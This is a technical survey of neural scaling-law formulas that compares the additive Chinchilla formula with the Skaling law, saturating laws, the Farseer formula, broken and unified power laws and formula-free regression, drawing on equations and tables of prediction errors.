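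The sign of the mixed derivative depends on $k$. Differentiating by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial N} = -k\,u^{k-1}\,\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1},$$

which is negative for any positive $k$, so a bigger model always has a lower predicted loss. Differentiating again, by $D$, gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial N\,\partial D} = k(k-1)\,u^{k-2}\,\left(\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1}\right)\left(\beta B D^{-\beta-1}\right).$$

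Every factor is positive except possibly $k - 1$, so the mixed derivative is negative when $k < 1$, zero when $k = 1$ and positive when $k > 1$. Extra data reduces $u$, and when $k < 1$ a smaller $u$ makes $u^{k-1}$ larger, so each added parameter lowers the loss by more. The single constant $k$ lets the effects of data and parameters interact without making extra parameters raise the loss.

The allocation formula also keeps its form, and only the fitted constants change. Since $u^k$ increases with $u$, the same $N$ and $D$ minimize both for a given budget.

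The exponent $k$ makes the formula harder to interpret, because the terms no longer give amounts of loss that a reader can add up. As $D$ grows without limit, the loss approaches $E + (A/N^{\alpha})^k$, so the effective size exponent is $k\alpha$. This product is the value to compare with $\alpha$ in an additive fit. On SK-Grid, the grid that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, $\alpha$ is 0.73 and $k$ is 0.31, which gives an effective exponent of 0.23. The additive fit to the same runs has an exponent of 0.34.

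The three-part interpretation that Hoffmann and colleagues gave their formula still applies. The floor is $E$, the loss from limited capacity is $(A/N^{\alpha})^k$, and the loss from limited training is the remainder, $u^k - (A/N^{\alpha})^k$. The remainder now depends on model size, as it does in the exact decomposition behind the Chinchilla formula. When $k < 1$, it is larger for larger models, with the amount of text fixed.

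### Results on two grids

The 404 Farseer configurations supplied 302 runs for fitting. The other 102 tested predictions for larger models or for more data. A further seven runs lay beyond the grid in both directions, with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters and 126 to 453 billion tokens. SK-Grid has 134 configurations, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, and three far runs. The average percentage errors were:

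| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the grid | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

In the first three rows, the extra exponent cuts the error by roughly half to two thirds. The last row would matter most to a developer, and there the results differ between the two grids. On SK-Grid the error falls from 5.17% to 0.70%, but this result is based on only three runs. On Farseer it falls from 2.46% to 2.31%, which is hardly an improvement because each of those figures varies by nearly 0.2 points between repeated fits.

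An appendix to the same paper suggests a reason. The constant $E$ is hard to estimate, and a mistake in it matters most where the rest of the loss is small. Videau and colleagues therefore refitted both formulas without it. They took pairs of runs in which one had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss, and fitted the differences:

$$L_j - L_i = u_j^k - u_i^k$$

The constant $E$ cancels, so it is estimated after the other constants, as the median of the observed losses minus the formula's other terms. Fitting this way reduces the plain additive formula's error on the seven far Farseer runs from 2.46% to 0.79%, but reduces the Skaling law's error only to 1.55%.

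In the longest-range test on the largest grid, the old additive formula with a better fitting method beats the new formula. This result does not rule out a real interaction, because the same method raises the additive formula's error on the more-data test to 2.61%, and its far error on SK-Grid is still 3.67%. But the far runs test both the height of the floor and the coupling, and a formula can get one right and the other wrong.

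In another test, Videau and colleagues forecast loss along fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, as laboratories usually do. They sorted Farseer runs into 14 such ratios and held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each, 112 in all. A single Skaling law fitted to the remaining runs had an average error of 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the additive formula and 0.99% for separate power laws in compute, one per ratio. Near the compute-optimal ratios, the separate power laws did slightly better than the Skaling law (0.77% against 0.88%), but a developer can't use them to choose a ratio.

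The strength of the coupling differs between datasets. On the two main grids, $k$ is between 0.31 and 0.45. For the runs behind the original Chinchilla paper, it is 0.77, and the extra exponent makes little difference. It raises the error for larger models from 1.16% to 1.28% and lowers the error for more data from 0.63% to 0.51%. For Farseer models trained and tested on code, $k$ is between 0.77 and 0.90. Videau and colleagues think the training recipe is partly responsible. They chose the learning rate and batch size of every SK-Grid run by a rule meant to be near-optimal, and badly tuned runs could hide or distort an interaction. Because $k$ depends on both the recipe and the dataset, a developer has to measure it for each new combination.

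Where the coupling is strong, it considerably changes the estimated best split of compute between parameters and tokens. On Farseer, the Skaling fit has $\alpha < \beta$, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls with compute, as $C^{-0.11}$. Two estimates that use only local slopes of the loss, with no scaling formula, give exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, while the additive fit gives +0.03. At $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive formula and between 20 and 40 under the other estimates. On SK-Grid, though, the Skaling fit has $\alpha > \beta$, so its best ratio rises with compute.

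### Fitting from the cheap edges

Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so on an evenly spaced grid the few runs that combine large models with long training use most of the budget. Videau and colleagues propose skipping those runs and training only two sets of models, which form an L on a chart of size against data. In one set, the smallest models train on a wide range of data amounts to show how loss falls with data. In the other, models of all sizes train briefly to show how loss falls with size.

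On Farseer this reduces the compute of the fitting runs from $5.0 \times 10^{22}$ to $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about a tenth. On SK-Grid the saving is smaller, about a factor of five. The errors of fits to the L-shaped sets were:

| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the grid | 2.51 | 0.85 | 2.19 | 0.33 |
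| Larger models | 4.32 | 0.89 | 6.09 | 0.77 |
| More data | 3.29 | 1.35 | 3.63 | 0.55 |
| Larger models and more data | 9.82 | 1.51 | 14.63 | 1.15 |

The additive formula fails badly here because it implies that large models gain only as much from long training as small ones do. An L-shaped set contains three corners of the rectangle, and the formula has to predict the fourth. If large models gain more, the forecast loss at that corner is too high. A full grid partly hides this problem because its runs near the fourth corner pull the fit towards them.

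With the Skaling law, a fit using a tenth of the compute is mostly as good as or better than an additive fit to the whole grid. Oddly, the far error in the Farseer column is lower with a tenth of the compute (1.51%) than with all of it (2.31%). This may be luck, since the 1.51% figure varies by 0.67 points between fits. Or the formula may still bend slightly the wrong way at the top of that grid, which would affect a full fit more.

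### A separate test on other models

Later in 2026, a team from OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project to develop open language models, independently tested the Skaling law on its own training runs. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and data, they tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and kept the lowest loss, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain any pattern in the results.

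Ajroldi and colleagues fitted both formulas to the five smaller sizes and predicted the largest. The root mean squared error was 0.0174 for the additive formula and 0.0056 for the Skaling law. For comparison, losses varied by about 0.0027 across five repeats of one small run with different random seeds. The additive formula's residuals again rose with data for small models and fell with data for large ones. They also tried adding a product term but dropped it because it needed a negative coefficient.

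Their estimate of $k$ was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03, which matches the value from the full Farseer grid. The agreement is striking because so much else differed, including the text, the tokenizer, the learning-rate schedule and the threshold in the Huber penalty. With their fitted constants, the corners of the rectangle come out as follows:

| | 6 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | Gain from extra data |
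|---|---|---|---|
| 48 million parameters | 3.08 | 2.88 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.48 | 2.11 | 0.37 |

The larger model gains nearly twice as much. An additive rule applied to the first three corners would predict 2.28 for the last one, which is 8% too high.

The test is a modest extrapolation, since the held-out model is 1.7 times the size of the largest fitted one. Ajroldi and colleagues trust such fits over roughly one order of magnitude and leave open what happens beyond that. Their result is good independent evidence that the interaction exists, but it doesn't settle the question raised by the Farseer runs far from the fitted range.

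### A ceiling and a term for overfitting

Bryant and Liu started from a different complaint. They work on machine learning for physics, where data is often scarce and models see the same examples many times. The additive formula has no way to distinguish $D$, the number of different examples, from $T$, the total number that the model processes. So they asked what a sensible formula should do when each resource becomes tiny or unlimited. In their view the loss should approach the following values, where $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

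| Limit | Loss should approach | Additive formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model size goes to zero | $L_0$ | Infinity |
| Unique data goes to zero | $L_0$ | Infinity |
| Training goes to zero | $L_0$ | Infinity |
| Model size unlimited, data and training finite | $L_0$ | $E + B/D^{\beta}$ |
| Model size and training unlimited, data finite | $L_0$ | No such case, since $T = D$ |
| All three unlimited | $E$ | $E$ |

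Their formula meets these conditions in two steps. First it adds up three sources of difficulty:

$$h = \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

The terms stand for undertraining, undercapacity and overfitting. The last one grows with model size and shrinks with unique data, on the theory that a big model with few examples memorizes them. The second step confines the loss between a floor and a ceiling:

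$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

When $h$ is zero the loss is $E$, and as $h$ grows the loss rises toward a ceiling of $L_0$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $L_0$ is fixed at $\ln V$, which leaves eight constants to fit. $L$ is the lowest validation loss at any point in the run rather than the final one, because an overfitting model can get worse as training continues.

To recover the additive formula, suppose that the model sees each example once, so $T = D$, and that the overfitting term is negligible. If $h$ is also small, $h/(1+h)$ is close to $h$, and the loss is approximately

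$$L \approx E + (L_0 - E)\left(\frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}\right).$$

This is the Chinchilla formula with $A = (L_0 - E)a$ and $B = (L_0 - E)b$. The next correction is $-(L_0 - E)h^2$, which is about 0.02 nats, or roughly 1% of the loss, for a typical run in the Chinchilla study.

Although Bryant and Liu had other aims, both of their additions produce the interaction that the derivative test found. The ceiling flattens the curve as $h$ rises, so a reduction in one source of difficulty is worth more when the others are already small. The overfitting term has the mixed derivative $-\gamma\delta c\,N^{\gamma-1} D^{-\delta-1}$, which is negative. It is also a product of powers of $N$ and $D$, like the term that Videau and colleagues rejected. The difference is that its coefficient is positive and it increases with $N$ by design. The formula accepts that more parameters can do harm,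 and for unlimited training on a fixed dataset it even gives the size at which this begins:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha\,a\,D^{\delta}}{\gamma\,c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

The lower limits in the table are less secure than the upper ones. An untrained model certainly guesses at random, but the claim that an infinitely large one would do no better is an assumption. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Bryant and Liu did find a best model size, which was about 250,000 parameters for 60,000 images. Yet the fitted $\gamma$ was only 0.11, so doubling the model size raises the overfitting term by 8%. For small transformers trained on simple stories $\gamma$ was 0.03, and in a problem about fluid flow it was zero to three decimal places. With $\gamma = 0$ the term depends on data alone, and the fitted formula no longer meets the fourth and fifth conditions.

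The ablations show which addition does the work. Bryant and Liu removed one part at a time, refitted the formula and predicted the most expensive tenth of the runs. The table gives RMSE$_{\log}$ on five published sets of language-model runs:

| Version | Chinchilla | Repeated data | Long training | 2020-style schedule | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
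| Full saturating formula | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| Without the ceiling | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.098 | 0.007 |
| Without the overfitting term | 0.021 | 0.114 | 0.017 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| One exponent, $c\,(N/D)^{\gamma}$ | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.005 |

On the Chinchilla and Farseer runs, nearly all of the improvement over the additive formula comes from the overfitting term. On Porian and colleagues' runs with a 2020-style schedule, all of it comes from the ceiling. This makes sense because some of those models have only 330,000 parameters and some runs use only 5 million tokens, so their losses are much closer to that of random guessing. The long-training column is weak evidence because that set has only 35 runs, of which four are held out. Replacing $h/(1+h)$ with $1 - e^{-h}$, another curve with the same floor and ceiling, made little difference on most of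 the sets.

The version with a single exponent has one constant fewer and predicts these five sets at least as well as the full formula. In Bryant and Liu's own experiments, where models saw the same data up to thousands of times, it was clearly worse. The overfitting term mattered most there too, and removing it raised the error on handwritten digits from 0.13 to 0.87. Bryant and Liu also compared their formula with several rivals and found it the most accurate in most of their tests.

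However, the overfitting term improves the fit on the Chinchilla and Farseer runs even though neither set repeats any text, which is a reason to doubt that the term measures overfitting. In the Chinchilla fit, $\gamma$ is 0.013, so the term hardly depends on model size. It acts as a second power law in data, with an exponent of 0.18 compared with 1.30 for the first, and contributes 64% of $h$ at the centre of the grid. Bryant and Liu acknowledge this and explain that runs with $T = D$ cannot separate the terms. The data do not show that overfitting caused most of the avoidable loss in the Chinchilla models, although the term's name suggests it.

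### A data exponent that changes with model size

Li and colleagues went further and let every part of the data term depend on the model. Their Farseer formula, which shares its name with the grid, is

$$L(N, D) = e^{a_3 N^{\gamma} + b_3} + e^{a_2 N^{\beta} + b_2}\, D^{-p(N)}, \qquad p(N) = e^{a_1 N^{\alpha} + b_1}.$$

For a fixed model size, this formula is the usual floor plus a power law in data. But the floor, the coefficient and the exponent $p(N)$ all change with model size, and describing those changes takes nine constants.

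They built it in stages. For each of 21 model sizes, the differences in loss between successive data budgets fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, which gave an exponent and a coefficient for that size. They then fitted curves to the 21 exponents and the 21 coefficients, choosing from a short list of simple transformations. The exponentials above fitted best, scoring 0.1125 (lower is better) against 0.1322 for plain power laws. Finally, they subtracted the data term, averaged what was left for each size and fitted the floor in the same way. The exponential's advantage was clearer there, with a score of 0.0011 against 0.0083.

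The staged procedure is necessary. When Li and colleagues fitted all nine constants at once, from more than 30,000 starting points, the errors were about ten times larger. With the staged fit, they report an average error of 0.50% on six runs outside the grid, including one of a model with 25 billion parameters, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula. Other groups that later refitted the formula disagree about how accurate it is.

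Reading it is another matter. Their published constants give these values, in bits per character, the unit of loss on this grid:

| Model size | Floor | Data exponent $p(N)$ | Fall in loss from 10 to 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.036 |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.046 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.058 |

The exponent halves as the model grows, but the last column shows that larger models learn more from extra data. This is because the coefficient also changes, and its effect outweighs the exponent's. Either number is therefore not very informative alone, and a reader used to the additive formula would wrongly infer from the exponent that large models learn less from extra data.

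The fitted formula also has no irreducible loss. Because $a_3$ is negative and $\gamma$ is positive, the floor falls towards zero as models grow, and nothing in the formula corresponds to the entropy of text. The Skaling law has a milder version of this problem on the same grid, where its $E$ is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the additive formula. Videau and colleagues warn against taking the 0.03 literally, because $k$ and $E$ can compensate for each other.

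There is no short equation for the best model size either. Li and colleagues say the derivative with respect to $N$ is too complex to analyse by hand, so they checked numerically that it stays negative. At their numerical optimum, the number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, whereas under the Skaling law, fitted to the same grid, it falls. They point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use high ratios, but this is weak support because developers also train small models for a long time to make them cheaper to run. The two estimates from local slopes support a falling ratio, at least within the range of the grid. A developer using the additive formula or the Skaling law can trace such a disagreement to whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, but with the Farseer formula it could come from any of the nine constants.

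## Broken power laws and other flexible curves

The Farseer formula matches the data more closely but is harder to interpret, though it still has a recognisable floor and data term. Other researchers ask only that a formula predict well. They argue that if measured curves bend, the formula should be able to bend in the same places, whether or not anyone can explain why. With a formula this flexible, a close fit is even weaker evidence than usual, so the case for using it rests on how well it predicts runs outside the fit.

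### A power law with bends

The best-known formula of this kind is the broken neural scaling law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted it from curves that astrophysicists use. It relates a measure of performance $y$, such as loss or error rate, to one quantity $x$, such as compute or data:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,F_1(x)\,F_2(x) \cdots F_n(x), \qquad F_i(x) = \left[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{-c_i f_i}$$

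With $a$ subtracted, the curve is a chain of $n+1$ nearly straight segments on log-log axes. The bends between them are the breaks.

| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | Floor that $y$ approaches as $x$ grows, like $E$ in the other formulas |
| $b$ | Offset, which sets the height of the first segment |
| $c_0$ | Downward slope of the first segment |
| $d_i$ | Value of $x$ at which break $i$ occurs |
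| $c_i$ | Change in slope at break $i$ |
| $f_i$ | Width of break $i$ (a small value makes it sharp) |

The first three constants describe an ordinary power law with a floor, and each break adds three more, so a curve with one break has six constants and a curve with three breaks has twelve.

To see how a break works, take a single factor of the product. When $x$ is far below $d_1$, the ratio $x/d_1$ is close to zero and the factor is close to 1, so it has no effect. When $x$ is far above $d_1$, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the two $f$'s cancel, which leaves $(x/d_1)^{-c_1}$. That is another power law, and it adds $c_1$ to the slope. In between, the downward slope is

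$$c_0 + c_1\,\frac{(x/d_1)^{1/f_1}}{1 + (x/d_1)^{1/f_1}},$$

which is exactly halfway between the old and new slopes at $x = d_1$.

Suppose that the floor is zero, $b$ is 4, and the slope changes from 0.1 to 0.3 at 1,000 units of compute. Then $c_0$ is 0.1, $d_1$ is 1,000, and $c_1$ is 0.2, the difference between the slopes. Multiplying compute by ten lowers the loss by 21% well before the break and by 50% well after it. The table compares a sharp break with a gradual one.

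| Compute | First segment, continued | Sharp break ($f_1 = 0.2$) | Gradual break ($f_1 = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both broken curves eventually follow the same second segment. Extending the first segment instead would give a prediction two and a half times too high in the last row.

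### Curves that a single power law cannot follow

An ordinary power law with a floor, $y = a + bx^{-c}$, has the derivatives

$$y' = -bc\,x^{-c-1} \qquad y'' = bc(c+1)\,x^{-c-2}.$$

With positive constants, $y'$ is negative and $y''$ is positive everywhere, so the curve always falls, and on linear axes it falls more and more slowly.

In double descent, the test loss falls as the model grows, then rises for a while, and then falls again. A broken power law can fit this shape with two breaks. The first has a negative $c_i$, large enough in magnitude to make the curve rise, and the second makes it fall again. Caballero and colleagues fitted published double-descent curves for translation models this way.

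Other curves have an inflection point, where a slow decline speeds up before it slows again. For example, a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers hardly improves until it has enough training examples, and then it improves quickly. Setting $c_0$ to zero makes the curve start flat at the level of random guessing. An earlier formula by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could express an inflection point but not a rise followed by a fall.

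Most of these cases involve task scores or unusual training setups. A language model's held-out loss is usually much smoother, so the extra flexibility helps less.

### The original tests

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula in 2022 on a public benchmark of scaling curves, most of them plotted against the amount of training data. They compared it with a plain power law, a power law with a floor and two variants, fitting each formula to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. The broken power law had the lowest error on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The next best formula had the lowest error on 14% and 10%.

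Within those totals, the size of the broken power law's gain depended on the kind of task. On the five language tasks that predict the held-out loss of ordinary language models, the power law with a floor was already very accurate, with errors between 0.03% and 0.17%. The broken power law did better on four of the five, and its errors were between 0.04% and 0.10%. On five machine-translation tasks the gain was larger, and in one case the error fell from 3.8% to 0.1%.

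So for language-model loss with a fixed model size, these tests show a small improvement over what already worked. The tests don't cover later formulas that take more than one input, such as the Skaling law or Bryant and Liu's saturating law.

Anyone using the formula has to choose the number of breaks, $n$. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest of the fitted runs, trying several values of $n$ on the rest, and keeping the value that best predicts the set-aside runs. The same test can help decide whether to discard the smallest runs, if a sharp break separates them from the others. This is sensible, but the forecast then depends on choices that the formula does not determine. The set-aside runs are also only slightly larger than the others, so the test can miss a bend at larger scales.

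### Several inputs at once

A curve in one variable can't divide a budget between model size and data. In May 2026, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the idea to any number of inputs, including the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the length of a model's reasoning. The building block is a broken power law in several variables. For model size and data it is

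$$K(N, D) = b\,N^{-p_0} D^{-q_0} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(1 + \left(\frac{N^{p_j} D^{q_j}}{d_j}\right)^{1/|f_j|}\right)^{-f_j}.$$

When all axes are logarithmic, the segments are now planes that meet along lines instead of at points. Each line satisfies $N^{p_j} D^{q_j} = d_j$, so the amount of data at which a bend occurs can depend on model size.

The unified law combines several such blocks. When the text never repeats and the training settings are fixed, it simplifies to

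$$L = E + \left(\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{Z}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = K(N, D) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

although the last two terms may have breaks of their own. These terms are the limits set by size alone and by data alone. $Z$ sets a ceiling. Substituting $h = R/Z$ gives $L = E + Z\,h/(1+h)$, which is the same floor and ceiling that Bryant and Liu used.

Without the ceiling and the breaks, the unified law reduces to the additive formula plus a product term. Videau and colleagues rejected adding that term because it needed a negative coefficient to fit their data. The unified law can also produce the interaction they found through its ceiling, which makes extra data more valuable to a large model than to a small one.

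The complete version nests further terms of this kind. They represent effects that hinder learning, such as a learning rate that is too high or a dataset the model has seen too often, so the predicted loss can rise as well as fall. Even the simplified version has nine constants before any breaks, and each break in both inputs adds four. Caballero and colleagues fit the law from 20 random starting points with 20,000 optimisation steps each, and penalise large exponents to keep the surface from bending too much.

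The unified law, unlike the additive formula, has no closed-form solution for the best model size. Finding the best size requires solving numerically for the point where increasing $N$ or $D$ by the same small percentage lowers the loss by the same amount, or $N\,\partial L/\partial N = D\,\partial L/\partial D$.

### How well the unified law predicts language models

Caballero and colleagues obtained the original Chinchilla runs from the team that trained them, and used published runs of a transformer and a recurrent network trained at a constant learning rate. The table gives RMSE$_{\log}$ for pretraining loss on held-out runs. The two middle columns show simplified versions of the unified law. "Bends only" is the block $K$ alone, and the next version adds the floor $E$ and the separate limits for size and data.

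| Runs | Additive formula | Bends only | Bends, floor and separate limits | Unified law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.0172 | 0.0099 | 0.0044 | 0.0038 |
| Transformer, constant learning rate | 0.0715 | 0.0398 | 0.0289 | 0.0080 |
| Recurrent network, constant learning rate | 0.0313 | 0.0307 | 0.0192 | 0.0047 |

On the Chinchilla runs, the typical error falls from about 1.7% to about 0.44% without the ceiling and 0.38% with it. The difference between the last two figures is about as large as the uncertainty of either. On the constant-learning-rate runs, however, adding the ceiling cuts the error by about three quarters.

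This agrees with Bryant and Liu's ablations. Two groups using different formulas have found that a ceiling helps when some of the fitted runs have barely begun to learn, and makes little difference otherwise.

The unified law was the most accurate on eight of nine language tasks. The nine include scores on common-sense questions and on predicting the last word of a passage, and one uses runs that repeat their training data. On that task, the unified law's error was 0.0078, compared with 0.0624 for a version of the additive formula extended to handle repeated data.

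### A small neural network in disguise

Taking the logarithm of $K$ turns its products into sums:

$$\ln K = \ln b - p_0 \ln N - q_0 \ln D - \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\,\text{softplus}\!\left(\frac{p_j \ln N + q_j \ln D - \ln d_j}{|f_j|}\right)$$

Softplus is the function $\ln(1 + e^z)$. It is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large, so its graph looks like a hinge with a rounded corner.

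The equation describes a neural network with one hidden layer, so fitting a broken power law is equivalent to training a small network on log-transformed data from the runs. The network's inputs are $\ln N$ and $\ln D$, and each break is one hidden unit. The unit multiplies the inputs by $p_j/|f_j|$ and $q_j/|f_j|$, adds the bias $-\ln d_j/|f_j|$, applies softplus and multiplies the result by the output weight $-f_j$. The equation's first three terms connect the inputs directly to the output through a linear function.

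By a standard theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired within a bounded region, given enough hidden units. Caballero and colleagues use this to show that four versions of their law have equal expressive power, meaning that with enough breaks, each can match any smooth surface that the others can. The version with only bends can approximate the other three, and each of those contains it as a special case.

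But the theorem applies only inside the bounded region. Outside the fitted runs, the versions can behave very differently, because each has a different set of regularities built in:

| Version | What it contains | Best on 23 image tasks | Best on 9 language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends only | $K$ | 2 | 0 |
| With limits | Adds a floor and a separate limit for each input | 2 | 1 |
| With ceilings | Adds ceilings and the effects of bad training settings | 5 | 0 |
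| Unified law | Adds overfitting | 14 | 8 |

(For eight of the language tasks, the version with ceilings is identical to the unified law, because no data repeats, and the table counts it as the unified law.)

The regularity that Caballero and colleagues stress most is what they call additive symmetry. A sum of two power laws is itself a broken power law with one break:

$$b\,x^{-c_0} + g\,x^{h} = b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \frac{x^{c_0+h}}{b/g}\right)$$

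The sharpness of this break depends entirely on how much the slope changes. In their experiments, transitions to a flat stretch and turns from falling to rising always seemed to follow this pattern. The unified law uses plain sums for those cases and keeps the adjustable sharpness for other bends.

If data grows without limit while model size stays fixed, the loss should level off. The sum $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ does this because its second term vanishes. A curve that relies on bends alone levels off only if its slopes in $D$ add up to exactly zero after the last break, and fitted slopes almost never do. A leftover slope of 0.01 would be hard to notice inside the grid, but it lowers the forecast by another 2.3% with every tenfold increase in data.

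This problem occurred with the recurrent network's common-sense scores, where the version with bends alone had an error of 0.265, about five times the additive formula's 0.052. That version was also less accurate than the additive formula on two other language tasks. On these tasks, adding bends did not help without a built-in assumption about how curves end.

One weakness of the ablation is that the four versions are equally expressive only if the number of breaks is unlimited. With the few breaks used in practice, they are different families with different numbers of constants. To address this, Caballero and colleagues trained a small network on a toy dataset while varying the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and the number of training steps. They compared two formulas with the same number of fitted constants, one with the additive structure for training settings and one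 without. The errors were close on the fitted runs, at 0.0349 and 0.0380 respectively, but differed more on the held-out runs, at 0.0511 and 0.0809. This is good evidence that the structure itself improves the forecast, although it comes from a single small experiment without a language model.

### Why nobody can forecast a distant break

Extrapolation may fail if a loss curve has a break beyond the largest run. Caballero and colleagues (2022) tested this on four-digit addition, where the error begins to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fitted data included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

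Part of the difficulty was noise, so they repeated the test with artificial points taken directly from the fitted curve, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. Without the noise, the forecast succeeded using data only up to the break, at about 415 examples, but it still failed with less.

The worked example shows why. A tenth of the way to the sharp break, the broken curve is below the continued first segment by only four parts in ten million. Halfway to the break, the gap is only 0.12%, about as large as the variation that Ajroldi and colleagues found between random seeds in one of their small runs. A careful experimenter could detect a gradual break earlier, because with $f_1 = 1$ the curve is already 1.9% below the continued first segment a tenth of the way to the break.

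The 2026 paper extends the result to several inputs, using a task in which a network has to discover which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. Training on this task shows no visible progress for hundreds of steps. Caballero and colleagues found that the unified law predicted the later course of training accurately, but again only when each break was a small distance from the region enclosed by the fitted runs.

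This limit does not favor a simpler formula such as the additive one, which cannot represent a later break at all. Anyone who uses the additive formula assumes that there isn't one, and a broken power law fitted to the same runs makes the same assumption about everything past its last break. The two differ only when a bend has already started to show in the data. Adding many small runs far below a sharp break may therefore do nothing for the forecast, while a few larger runs near the break can change it completely.

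### Regression without a formula

If the formula is really a small neural network, a researcher might as well use an ordinary one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) recommend this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a paper mainly about models trained on random walks through graphs. They argue that the additive formula has little theoretical support and often fits poorly, and that researchers should replace it with standard regression methods.

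They tested the idea on the 245 Chinchilla runs that *Chinchilla Scaling* had reconstructed, minus five outliers. Each time, they chose 80% of the runs at random for fitting and predicted the other 20%, and they averaged the results over 20 such splits. They compared three methods:

- The additive formula, with its five constants.
- A neural network with three layers and a width of 512, which has about 264,000 weights.
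- Kernel regression, which predicts the loss of a new run from a weighted combination of the fitted runs, with the most influence going to those of similar size and data.

Both regressions had close to half the mean squared validation error of the additive formula. Because the errors are squared, the typical error was about 30% smaller. The network had over a thousand weights per run but did not simply memorize the data, because Barkeshli and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and stopped training once the loss no longer improved.

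The result is convincing evidence that the additive formula misses something inside the grid, which agrees with the saddle-shaped errors that Videau and colleagues found. It is weak evidence about forecasting, because random splits test only interpolation.

Both methods probably become less reliable further from the fitted runs. Barkeshli and colleagues used the network to find the best model size at each level of compute, and in almost all cases they had to cut off the ends of the range by hand because the results there were spurious. The kernel method has a more basic problem, which is that the influence of each fitted run fades with distance. For a model much larger than any in the grid, the prediction therefore drifts back towards the average loss of the fitted runs. A developer would take this to mean that the larger model will be worse than models already trained.

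The change of method made little difference to how compute should be divided. The best model size grew as $C^{0.48}$ with the network and as $C^{0.51}$ with the additive formula.

Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions are not interpretable. As a compromise for readers who want interpretable constants, they also fitted a power law with a floor to the loss as a function of data, separately for each model size. The mean squared error was about a sixth of the additive formula's. The data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across model sizes, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to let it vary. But these fits require three constants per model size and can't be used to predict the loss at a size that nobody has trained.

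*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by training a network on 144 public training runs to predict how a model's scores on 66 tasks will change as training continues. The network receives the scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve from loss to score.

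Hu and colleagues also included a broken power law in the comparison. Both it and the S-shaped curve had about four times the error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, even though both received the true future loss as an input. The learned network did better on the unfamiliar families too. This is a success for prediction without a formula, but forecasting the loss of a larger model is a different task. The network needs the start of a run to predict the rest of it, so the developer must begin the expensive run before getting a prediction.

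### Letting AI search for the formula

A program can also search for a formula, which is a middle option between fixing one in advance and using none. Haowei Lin and colleagues tried this in *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, using an AI agent called SLDAgent on a benchmark of eight prediction problems. The agent starts with a power law and a standard fitting routine, then repeatedly rewrites both and keeps the versions that score well. Changing them together makes sense because a good formula can look worse than a bad formula if it is fitted poorly, as Li and colleagues found when they tried to fit all nine Farseer constants at once. On these problems, the agent's formulas extrapolated better than established ones written by people.

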